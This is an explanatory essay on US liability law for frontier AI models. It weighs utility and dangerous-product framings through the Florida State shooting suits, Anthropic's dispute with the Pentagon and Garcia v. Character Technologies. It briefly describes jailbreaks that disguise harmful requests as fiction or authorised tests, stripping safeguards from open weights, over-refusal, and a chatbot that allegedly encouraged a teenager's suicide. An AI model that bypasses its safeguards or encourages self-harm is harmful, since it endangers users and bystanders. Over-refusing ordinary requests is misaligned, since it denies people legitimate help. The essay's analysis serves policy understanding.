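# Is a highly capable general-purpose AI model more like a utility or a dangerous product?

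## The question and the legal terms it turns on

Any company that sells a widely useful tool will have some customers who commit crimes with it, and American law has no single rule for how much the supplier is to blame. A telephone company must carry anyone's calls and is rarely liable for what callers say. One federal statute protects websites that host other people's posts, and another protects gun makers from many suits over shootings. None of these rules exactly fits frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Lawyers, legislators and developers (the companies that train the models and decide how to release them) disagree about which rule to adapt. They tend to argue over whether a model is a utility, like electricity, whose supplier is not to blame for what people do with it, or a dangerous product, whose maker must design it with misuse in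 mind.

### One request, four suppliers

Florida prosecutors believe that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, advised the man accused of killing two people and wounding six at Florida State University in April 2025. According to their account in Newsday, it advised him on the gun, the ammunition and the gun's use at short range, and on the time and place that would offer the most potential victims. Target shooters and nervous householders ask similar questions about guns and ammunition every day. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation in April 2026. *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI* (Schneider, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokeswoman as saying that the chatbot gave factual answers available across public sources and did not encourage anything illegal.

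In the first case, someone asks a friend the question over the telephone. The telephone company knows which two numbers it connected and for how long. It does not listen to the call, and wiretapping law largely forbids it to. It cannot distinguish this call from millions of others by subject, and it adds nothing to the friend's answer.

A search engine receives the same words in readable form. Its software selects and ranks pages that other people wrote, but the company decides how the ranking works. It can move a page down, remove it, or put a crisis line above the results. It may also have the man's earlier searches. A search engine that puts an AI-written summary at the top is less separate from the content it shows than one that only lists other people's pages.

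At a gun shop the clerk hears the question and sees who is asking. A licensed dealer must normally run a background check before a sale, and may turn away a buyer who talks of revenge. The clerk probably has no idea what the man asked anyone else last week. But the shop contributes the gun, without which the rest is talk. (The accused man in Florida did not need a shop. Investigators say that he used his stepmother's former service weapon.)

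An AI model on a company's servers shares features with all of these. The servers process every word, often with the whole conversation, so a question about ammunition may appear a few lines below one about when a building is busiest. Employees need not read any of it, though automated monitoring can. The model writes the answer itself, tailors it to the user and takes follow-up questions, though it supplies no weapon. The developer also chose in advance, through training, what kinds of request the model should decline.

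How much the developer knows as a result is disputed. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI told a federal court in September 2026 that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn. A developer can have the text on a server without understanding the plan. The harder question is when a court should treat the text as notice of the plan.

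### How a model comes to refuse

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, explains that a model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. The model's behaviour depends on a vast array of numbers called weights or parameters. Developers start with more or less random weights. A learning algorithm then feeds the model text, much of it from the internet, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. After enough repetitions, the model predicts text well but can do little else, and no one has written in rules about particular subjects, such as pistols.

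Developers later train the model to refuse, which means declining to answer a request or carry out a task. One method is fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. Annotators take requests for, say, help with making weapons and pair each with the reply they want. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers use human judgements to train a separate reward model. The reward model scores the main model's replies, and training shifts the main model's weights towards replies that score well. Both methods build the tendency to refuse into the weights. A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and add a filter, which is software that inspects requests or replies and blocks or diverts some of them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent queries on some sensitive topics to a less capable model instead.

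None of these safeguards is fully reliable. Users can get around them, or "jailbreak" the model, for example by presenting a harmful request as fiction or as an authorised safety test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported in December 2025 that it had found weaknesses in every system it had tested, though attacks on the best-protected models took longer and had to be more sophisticated. Models also "over-refuse", which means they decline harmless or useful requests, such as a target shooter's question about ammunition.

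A developer's control over a model after release depends on how it gives people access. Most frontier developers keep the weights on servers they control and let customers use the model through a website or a programming interface. These developers can then watch for suspicious patterns of use, check a user's age or profession before unlocking certain abilities, correct the model and cut off users. Some give a few trusted organisations more access than the public gets.

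With open weights, the developer publishes the numbers that make up the model, and anyone can run and alter it without the developer's control. Ramakrishnan points out that a person with modest technical skill can fine-tune the safeguards away and that the developer cannot recall the copies. Open weights also have advantages. They let outside researchers examine a model's inner workings, which researchers generally cannot do through a company's servers, and they reduce a few large firms' control over the technology. But a developer that has published its weights is more like a gun maker after the sale, because it can no longer turn users away, whereas a developer that runs the model on its own servers handles every request, as a search engine does.

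### The liability rules

Most of the relevant rules belong to tort law, under which an injured person can sue for compensation. The default rule is negligence, which makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Negligence already covers AI developers, because everyone has a general duty not to carelessly injure other people or their property (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024).

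How much care is reasonable? The best-known answer comes from Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. In January 1944 a barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose from a Manhattan pier, drifted against a tanker whose propeller holed her, and sank with her cargo of flour. Tugs close by had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The attendant had left twenty-one hours before she broke loose. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

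B < P × L

Hand thought it fair to require an attendant on board during working hours in a crowded wartime harbour, and the barge's owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

To see how the formula might apply to a developer, take some invented figures. Suppose a model without a certain filter has a 1 per cent chance each year of enabling an attack that does $500 million of damage, and the filter would cut that chance to 0.2 per cent. The expected loss falls from $5 million to $1 million a year, a saving of $4 million. If the filter costs $2 million a year, leaving it out is negligent. But suppose the filter also blocks so many harmless requests that users lose $3 million worth of help a year. If a court counts that loss, B is $5 million, which is more than the saving, and a careful developer could leave the filter out. Real cases will be less clear because P is hard to estimate.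 The AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional notes that there are hardly any quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk.

Juries seldom see this formula. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation, and courts give weight to safety statutes and industry practice. The claimant must also link the carelessness to the injury. This is difficult in cases of third-party misuse, where someone causes harm by using the product or service to commit a wrong. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend not to hold the supplier liable if it could not have foreseen the misuse. Frontier developers publicly warn that people may misuse their models, which makes it hard for them to argue that they could not have foreseen it. But courts can interpret foreseeability broadly or narrowly, and some have protected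 gun makers even from suits over foreseeable misuse, partly for policy reasons.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless. Under this rule, the developer in the example would owe the $500 million after an attack even if it had installed the filter. Courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area. They are slow to add new activities, and they usually don't apply it to a manufacturer once the dangerous object has left its possession.

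Products liability is the set of special rules that make sellers answer for harm from defective products. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a private body whose "Restatements" of the law many courts follow, proposed that a seller should pay for injuries from an unreasonably dangerous defective product even if it had taken all possible care. The text is in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook chapter, next to the 1998 version that superseded it. The later version distinguishes three kinds of defect:

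- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, however careful the maker was. For a model, this might be a corrupted copy of the weights on one server.
- A design defect is a flaw in the design of a whole product line. The 1998 text looks for a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable risk.
- A warning defect is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings.

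A complaint that a model should have refused is usually a complaint about design, since the developer gave every copy the same training.

Courts use two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, courts weigh the dangers of the design against its benefits, taking into account the cost and drawbacks of a safer one. In California, once the claimant shows that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the defendant has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

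The choice of test matters for misuse because the victim is not the consumer, who may have got what he expected. Ramakrishnan cites a suit against a fertiliser manufacturer by people injured when a third party made a bomb from its product. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because the plaintiffs could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. The risk-utility test takes better account of harm to bystanders, but it is so close to Hand's formula for negligence that "strict" is a poor description of liability under it.

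Whether software counts as a product is also unsettled. A federal trial court in Florida held in 2025 that a chatbot was one. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reported that in October 2026 OpenAI was asking another Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the university shooting, arguing in part that ChatGPT is not a product.

Vicarious liability is liability for another's wrong. For example, an employer is liable for a delivery driver's careless crash even if it chose and supervised the driver well. The rule requires that the driver did something wrong, and a model is not a legal person who can commit a tort, so applying the rule to AI would require some new legal doctrine. Interest in doing so has grown with model agency, which is a model's capacity to plan and act toward a goal with little human direction.

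A legislature can also bar a claim outright, which is called statutory immunity. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from claims over material their users post. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 protects gun makers and dealers, with exceptions, from claims over criminal misuse. A safe harbour is immunity that depends on the company meeting stated conditions, such as following an approved safety standard. Contracts give weaker protection. Software companies routinely disclaim liability in their terms of service, but those terms don't bind bystanders, who never agreed to them.

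### What each label contains

"Utility" and "dangerous product" are each shorthand for several rules. A utility, such as an electricity company, supplies an essential service and has a duty to serve anyone who asks and pays, on equal terms. A regulator oversees its prices and approves its terms of service, which often limit what the company owes when the service fails. Common carriers, such as railways and telephone companies, must also serve everyone on equal terms. People who call AI models a utility may want only one of these rules. A start-up that fears losing access to a model wants the duty to serve, while a developer facing a lawsuit wants the limit on liability but probably not the price regulation.

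Unlike a utility, the seller of a dangerous product can choose its customers, within the limits of discrimination and licensing law, and can raise its prices or stop selling. In return, it is responsible for the product's design.

Existing law mixes these rules. In 1994 the Federal Communications Commission freed mobile telephone companies from filing their prices with it, but kept their duty to serve on reasonable request. An electricity company may owe little or nothing for a blackout but a great deal for a fire started by a badly kept line. Gun makers sell a dangerous product, yet Congress has given them strong protection against suits over its misuse. Websites may exclude anyone they like and still have the protection of Section 230 for the posts they keep.

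A legislature could be just as selective with AI. It could make developers sell access to all businesses on equal terms and hold them responsible for design. Or it could let developers choose their customers and put a cap on the damages they pay. Hyperdimensional suggests a bargain in which developers accept a central regulator, perhaps one like the Food and Drug Administration, in exchange for a safe harbour or firm limits on liability. That would take two elements of the utility model, oversight and limited liability, without obliging developers to serve anybody.

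Some utility rules conflict with some product rules. It would be unfair, for example, to blame a company for serving a customer whom the law forbade it to turn away. But a duty to serve a person need not be a duty to fulfil every request. The law could require a developer to open an account for any adult who pays, and still require its model to refuse when one of them asks where he would find the most victims. A telephone company cannot separate customers from requests in this way because it does not listen to calls. A developer that has published its weights cannot do so either, because it has no accounts to open and no requests to decline. Responsibility for design is the main utility or product rule that could still bind such a developer.

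## The case for treating a model as neutral infrastructure

People who compare AI models to electricity or the telephone network think a supplier of something nearly everyone uses should not judge each customer's purposes, but they use the comparison differently. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, uses it to describe a business. Many software developers and investors use it to argue that the law should punish misuse and leave toolmakers alone. Some legal scholars use it to argue for more regulation, including a duty to sell to competitors. In 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded a contract under which a developer could no longer choose which lawful uses of its model to allow. The developer refused, and the two are still in court.

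### Intelligence on a meter

In 2026 Altman told an infrastructure summit held by the investment firm BlackRock that he sees a future where "intelligence is a utility, like electricity or water", which people buy from OpenAI on a meter. According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*, he was discussing supply with Adebayo Ogunlesi, a member of OpenAI's board. AI companies sell tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Each token uses computing power, so when demand exceeds capacity, a company must raise its prices or leave some customers unserved. Altman wants enough capacity to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", a phrase he borrowed from the energy industry while admitting that it didn't quite work there.

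Altman's remark is better read as a forecast of how AI will be sold than as a legal theory. A meter is only a way of charging, and a taxi company still pays when bad brakes cause a crash, even though its taxis have meters. The remark doesn't imply that OpenAI must serve everyone, that a regulator should approve its prices, or that the law should limit what it owes to people whom its models help to injure. A lawyer could argue for that limit on the grounds that a company selling something as uniform as electric current has no way to judge its uses. But ChatGPT writes a different answer for each user, and OpenAI's own terms forbid some uses.

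Critics mostly object to the prospect of public money. Governments subsidise many utilities, and Gizmodo took the word "utility" as a hint that OpenAI expects the same. Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, had earlier said that she expected a federal "backstop" for its spending on data centres, and Altman had said that the government would end up as "the insurer of last resort". On this reading, OpenAI would get a utility's public support without its price controls or duty to serve. Defenders reply that both executives later withdrew the suggestion of a government guarantee, and that building more capacity lowers prices for everybody. That addresses what OpenAI has asked for, but if a company as necessary as a waterworks ran out of money, a government might well rescue it unasked.

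### Laws for uses, not for tools

The second version is a legal argument that predates Altman's remark. Willison (2024) quotes Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, objecting to a California bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest models. The governor vetoed the bill later that year. Howard wrote that the creator of a model cannot ensure that nobody ever uses it for harm, any more than the developer of a web browser, calculator or word processor can. He argued that if the law made such creators liable anyway, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to make general-purpose tools. He would regulate applications instead, above all in high-risk areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

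The argument is that a model's users know more than its developer about what they are using it for. A locksmith, a tenant who has lost her keys and a burglar might all ask a model how a common lock fails, in the same words, and the developer has to guess the purpose of each question. Similarly, a hospital that uses a model to sort emergency patients knows who the patients are, can test the model on past cases and can keep a nurse in charge of the result. The developer may not even know that the hospital is a customer. Regulating the hospital therefore makes the party best placed to prevent a mistake responsible for doing so, and a law against burglary applies to the burglar whatever tool he used.

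Open weights strengthen Howard's case, because a developer gives up control of its model when it publishes the weights. If a small laboratory were liable for every later use of its model, its only safe choice would be to keep the weights private. Most of the value of open weights goes to people other than the developer, and they would then lose it.

This position had powerful supporters by early 2026. In December 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has large investments in AI, proposed federal legislation that would target harmful uses of AI rather than the development of models. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. That is closer to an immunity than anything in Howard's statement, which called for changing what governments regulate. OpenAI relies on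 a similar idea in the Florida shooting suits, where its defence is that a third party committed the crimes.

Critics answer that a model differs from a word processor because it can compose a ransom note, not just store one that somebody else wrote, and because its developer has already trained it to decline some requests of that kind. They also argue that Howard's premise is too weak to support his conclusion. No developer can *ensure* that its model is never misused, but negligence law requires only reasonable care. A car maker, for example, must fit sound brakes even though it cannot ensure that nobody drives its cars into a crowd.

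Defenders reply that a standard of reasonable care becomes harder on developers after a disaster, because a jury will notice the one filter that the developer left out but not the millions of useful answers it would have blocked. They add that even a developer that wins has to pay its lawyers, which a large company can do and a start-up perhaps can't. These concerns about the cost and uncertainty of lawsuits are serious, but a legislature could address them with a clear safety standard, or with an exemption for small developers, and still keep a duty of care for the companies that run frontier models on their own servers. Howard's argument works well against strict liability and against heavy duties for small publishers of open weights, but it gives much less support to a general immunity.

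### Equal access to a concentrated market

The scholars who take the word "utility" most literally worry about the power of a few companies over everyone who needs their technology. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman describe the industry as a stack of layers, with chips at the bottom, then the cloud computing services that rent out those chips, then the models, and finally the applications that people use. The lower layers are expensive to enter, so few firms compete there. A firm that is strong in one layer can also favour its own business in the next.

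A developer may sell both access to its model and a coding assistant built on it. If rival assistants need the same model, the developer could charge them more, serve them more slowly or cut them off. Something like this happened in June 2025, when Anthropic reduced the direct access of Windsurf, a coding start-up, to its Claude models while OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf. Anthropic may have had good reasons not to supply a company that a competitor might soon own, but existing law mostly left the decision to Anthropic.

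Narechania and Sitaraman would regulate AI under the American law of networks, platforms and utilities, which developed around railways, telephone companies, banks and power suppliers. Its tools include a utility's duty to serve on equal terms and structural separation, which would forbid a company to own businesses in two neighbouring layers, such as cloud computing and models. Narechania and Sitaraman also favour public options, in which the government would build some computing capacity or models of its own.

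This programme would require much more public control than AI developers now face. Somebody would have to decide which customers are similar, hear complaints and perhaps review prices. Developers could also still be liable for harm, because a duty of equal access settles who may buy and on what terms but doesn't settle who pays when a model gives a customer dangerous help. Courts have held carriers liable for their own carelessness while requiring them to serve everyone. A scholar can therefore favour equal access while opposing any limit on liability.

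Opponents of this version say the market for models is not a monopoly, because several companies sell frontier models, new competitors keep appearing, and customers can change supplier. Utility regulation might protect today's leaders by giving newcomers more compliance work than they can handle, and a developer that has to share its best model with rivals may spend less on building the next one. The scholars reply that a small customer still has little bargaining power when there are only three or four suppliers, that chips and cloud services are more concentrated than models are, and that regulators find it much harder to open a market after one firm has closed it. Both sides could cite the Pentagon's experience in 2026. The Pentagon found other suppliers but took months to move its classified work to them, even though it is a far bigger customer than any start-up.

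### The Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in 2025, and national security users received a version called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms for these users were looser than its commercial terms and permitted, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

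In the autumn of 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop all such restrictions and let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) ordered its officials by memorandum to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and to use models free from usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications". *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (Axios, 2026) reported that the Department was pressing four leading developers to agree to all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

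The Department's first reason was about authority. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it would not let any company dictate terms for its operational decisions (Salcedo, 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*). Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and on this view a supplier should not add its own prohibitions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, also gave a practical reason, telling Pirate Wires that he could not predict the future or know every exception that a department of three million people would need. He later said in court papers that Anthropic had expected the Department to phone for permission in real time when it wanted an exception.

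Michael also feared dependence on Claude, which had until recently been the only AI model authorised for classified work. Fortune (2026) quotes him imagining that the software failed, or that "some refusal happened", in the middle of a fight and left American forces at risk. This worry is separate from the dispute over contract terms, which limit what the customer may legally do, because a trained refusal can stop a task under way. Deleting the two prohibitions from the contract would not by itself have changed which tasks the model refused. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a milder version of this problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts and Anthropic had to help fix it.

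Anthropic gave a separate reason for each exception. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that frontier models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, though he thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital. He argued that surveillance law had fallen behind. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can now assemble these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life. He accepted that the Department, not a private company, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The company also insisted that every version of its proposed terms allowed missile defence, according to Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense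 exchange over missile attacks*.

The first reason is a maker's statement about what its product can safely do, like a load limit on a bridge, and an infrastructure owner can set such a limit and remain neutral. The second is a judgement that a lawful use is wrong. A telephone company that refused to connect lawful calls because it disapproved of their purpose would no longer be acting as a common carrier, even if its motives were good. The case for neutrality is therefore strongest against the surveillance exception. But if Amodei is right that the law was not written with such tools in mind, surveillance is also where "all lawful uses" protects the public least.

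On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until the evening of 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate the company a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving some six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

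The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Two days later, Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation plainly covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the Department. Talks had not quite ended either, and in a 4 March email to Amodei about the latest draft contract, Michael said they were "very close". Anthropic nevertheless sued on 9 March. It filed in two courts because the Department had relied on two different statutes.

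In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026 and set aside the designation made under the first statute, a procurement law that defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a deployed model, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She wrote that the Department was free to choose another supplier, but that it had gone much further to punish a critic, which violated the First Amendment. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued against her decision for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty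 created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Department's designation under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It had refused in April to suspend the designation while the case went on. The law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic said that it had no remote "kill switch". Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Department cannot keep using old versions for ever. He also held that the Department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract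 term, not for its views on AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside neighbouring words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate subversion and deceit, not a contractor's open enforcement of terms that the government dislikes. She warned that, under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

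The majority's reasoning is a problem for the view that a model is neutral infrastructure. The Department wanted a supplier with no say over lawful uses, and the court let it exclude Anthropic partly because a developer always has some say, through training. That is true of every company that trains a model, including Google, OpenAI and xAI. All three accepted the Department's terms, according to Michael, as SecurityWeek reported. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September the Department was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models.

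On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former US officials from both parties supported the request. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

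Neither court has held that a developer must sell its model for every lawful use. If Anthropic wins, the Department can still buy from companies that accept its terms, and if Anthropic loses, it can still refuse those terms and go without the military's business. A duty to serve would have to come from Congress or from an order under the Defense Production Act, like the one Hegseth threatened. The Department's January memorandum requires contracts to drop suppliers' usage limits, but it does not address who is liable if a model picks out the wrong target in a lawful use that its maker had advised against.

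## The case for treating a model as a dangerous product

People who call a frontier model a dangerous product argue that when it injures someone, the developer is usually the one that could have prevented it. The developer chose the training data, ran the tests, decided what the model should refuse and picked the release date. A business that builds an app on the model can add instructions and filters, but it seldom sees the training data or the test results, and a bystander has no say in any of these decisions. The developer also profits from selling the model, so on this view it should pay for the injuries the model causes.

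### Who can prevent the harm, and who can pay for it

American courts have faced this problem with earlier technologies. In the nineteenth century, an injured person could usually sue only the business that had sold him the product. In 1916, New York's highest court let Donald MacPherson sue Buick over a car with a defective wheel, although he had bought the car from a dealer. With mass production, a shopper hurt by an exploding bottle could not know what had gone wrong in the bottling plant, so courts stopped requiring proof of carelessness. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, expects the law to adapt to AI in the same way (*Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

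An old argument for strict liability is that a manufacturer can spread losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model with 50 million paying customers contributes to injuries that cost 400 families a total of $200 million a year. The average loss is $500,000 per family, which would ruin many of them. If the developer covers the losses by raising its prices, each customer pays $4 more a year.

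Lawsuits also bring out information. Drug makers must run clinical trials before approval, but some side effects appear only when a much larger and more varied population takes the drug. Sharkey points out that the threat of lawsuits gives the maker a reason to keep looking for these side effects. Similarly, a developer's own testers find only some of the ways a model can go wrong, and millions of users find more.

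Sharkey would have courts look for the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm at least expense. People who want to regulate uses argue that this is the business using the model, and sometimes it is. But when one jailbreak works on every copy of a model, a single fix by the developer protects everybody.

She would also hold developers responsible for some changes that other people make to their models. She relies on *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), in which the Supreme Court held that a maker of bare-metal ship equipment could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. She compares the asbestos to abusive images on which a customer fine-tunes an image generator. The comparison is loose, because the Court was applying maritime law and limited the duty to equipment that *required* the dangerous part, whereas an image generator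 works well without abusive training data.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was fourteen when he downloaded Character A.I. in April 2023. The app let users talk with chatbots that played celebrities, therapists and fictional characters. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he fell in love with a chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, left his school basketball team and spent more and more time alone in his room. Some of his conversations on the app were sexual. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and told the chatbot that he could come home to it right away. The chatbot encouraged him to, and he killed himself moments later.

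Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let all but one of the contested claims go forward (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, 2025). At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so Garcia did not yet have to prove that the chatbot had caused her son's death.

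The defendants argued that Character A.I. was a service, to which strict products liability does not apply. Conway accepted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products. Courts have, for example, rejected product claims against makers of video games that allegedly inspired killings. But a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's app as a product when a person hit by a Lyft driver argued that its design had distracted the driver. Conway likewise treated Character A.I. as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expressions in it.

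Garcia complained about both the app's design and the ideas its chatbots expressed in remarks about sex and suicide. The alleged design defects were that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had its chatbots imitate human habits such as stuttering. Conway reasoned that these defects had made the harmful conversations possible, so the product claims could proceed.

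Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet law, rejects the distinction between an app's design and what it communicates. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on his blog, he argued that nobody can describe an app's defects without describing what it communicates, and that its design is itself a form of expression. He is right about some features, such as a chatbot's stutter, which is part of what it communicates to the user. But one can describe a missing age check without mentioning any conversation. Goldman believes the First Amendment forbids the government to require age checks online, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornography sites.

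Conway's distinction is harder to apply to the Florida State University shooting. A complaint that ChatGPT gave the accused man facts about ammunition is about information, while a complaint that OpenAI had no adequate system for noticing where the conversation was heading is about design. A complaint that the model should have refused is partly about each, because refusal training is a design choice that only affects what the model tells the user.

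The defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim. Conway allowed them to rely on their users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared it to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining how it was similar. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves a decision to a language model. Goldman called this part of the ruling plainly wrong, arguing that stringing words together is speech. An appeals court might well have agreed with him, but that would not have ended the case, because American law allows some suits over speech, such as fraud and defamation suits.

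Google's part in the case matters to any company that supplies a model for someone else's app. Character's founders had developed a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google, which declined to release it in 2021 for safety reasons. They left to start Character, which ran on Google's chips. In 2024 Google licensed their model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired them. A Google spokesperson said the company did not create or manage the app "or any component part of it", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

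Conway held that Google could be liable as the maker of a defective component if, as Garcia alleged, it had built the first version of the underlying model and helped integrate it into the app. Google would not be liable just because Character Technologies had used similar technology that Google had made public. Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly assisted the wrongdoing, because its researchers had studied the dangers and it had tailored its computing services to Character Technologies' needs. A supplier of routine business services is not liable on that second theory, so an ordinary cloud company has some of the protection that a utility might want.

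Under the component ruling, a plaintiff who sues a model's supplier over another company's app must show that the model was defective or that the supplier took a substantial part in a harmful integration. This is narrower than Goldman feared. Goldman expected the ruling to make every supplier strictly liable for other companies' apps and to push developers to offer only their own. But Garcia identified the model's humanlike manner as the defect in her complaint, and other plaintiffs can make the same claim about any chatbot model.

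No appeals court reviewed these rulings. The National Law Review noted that Conway refused to certify an early appeal in July 2025. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, and scenarica's *The Warning Label* described the settlement as a package of cases across four states. The order remains one trial judge's reading of Florida law, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

### Product or service

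Courts created the exception for services to protect professionals. A doctor or an architect uses judgement in each case, and courts ask whether it was reasonable. Information has been harder to classify. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by people who became severely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The court treated the book's contents as thought and expression, but accepted that navigation charts for pilots could be products. Sharkey reports that an AI system has already put someone in hospital by misidentifying a mushroom, and asks whether its answer was more like the book or the chart.

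She would instead ask whether the reasons for products liability apply. They apply best to mass-produced things that could injure many people. On that approach, ChatGPT resembles off-the-shelf software, because everyone starts with the same underlying code, while an agent that a supplier has fine-tuned on one law firm's documents is closer to a service. One objection is that users receive different answers, but a claim of defective design concerns the training and safeguards that all users share, which are as uniform as the design of a car. A California state court used reasoning similar to the objection in a social media case, holding that products liability assumes a static thing and that users did not experience the platforms in a uniform way.

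The American Law Institute's 1998 text treats electricity as a product when its distribution and use are similar enough to those of ordinary goods. Calling a model a utility therefore would not rule out product claims against OpenAI, even if Altman is right that the company will sell intelligence like electricity.

Lawyers who follow these cases see courts moving towards the product label. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practitioners, treats *Garcia* as an extension of rulings on social media design, where plaintiffs have already won a $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, however, describes the product question as still open after *Garcia*. That understates Conway's holding on the design claims but fairly describes American law as a whole.

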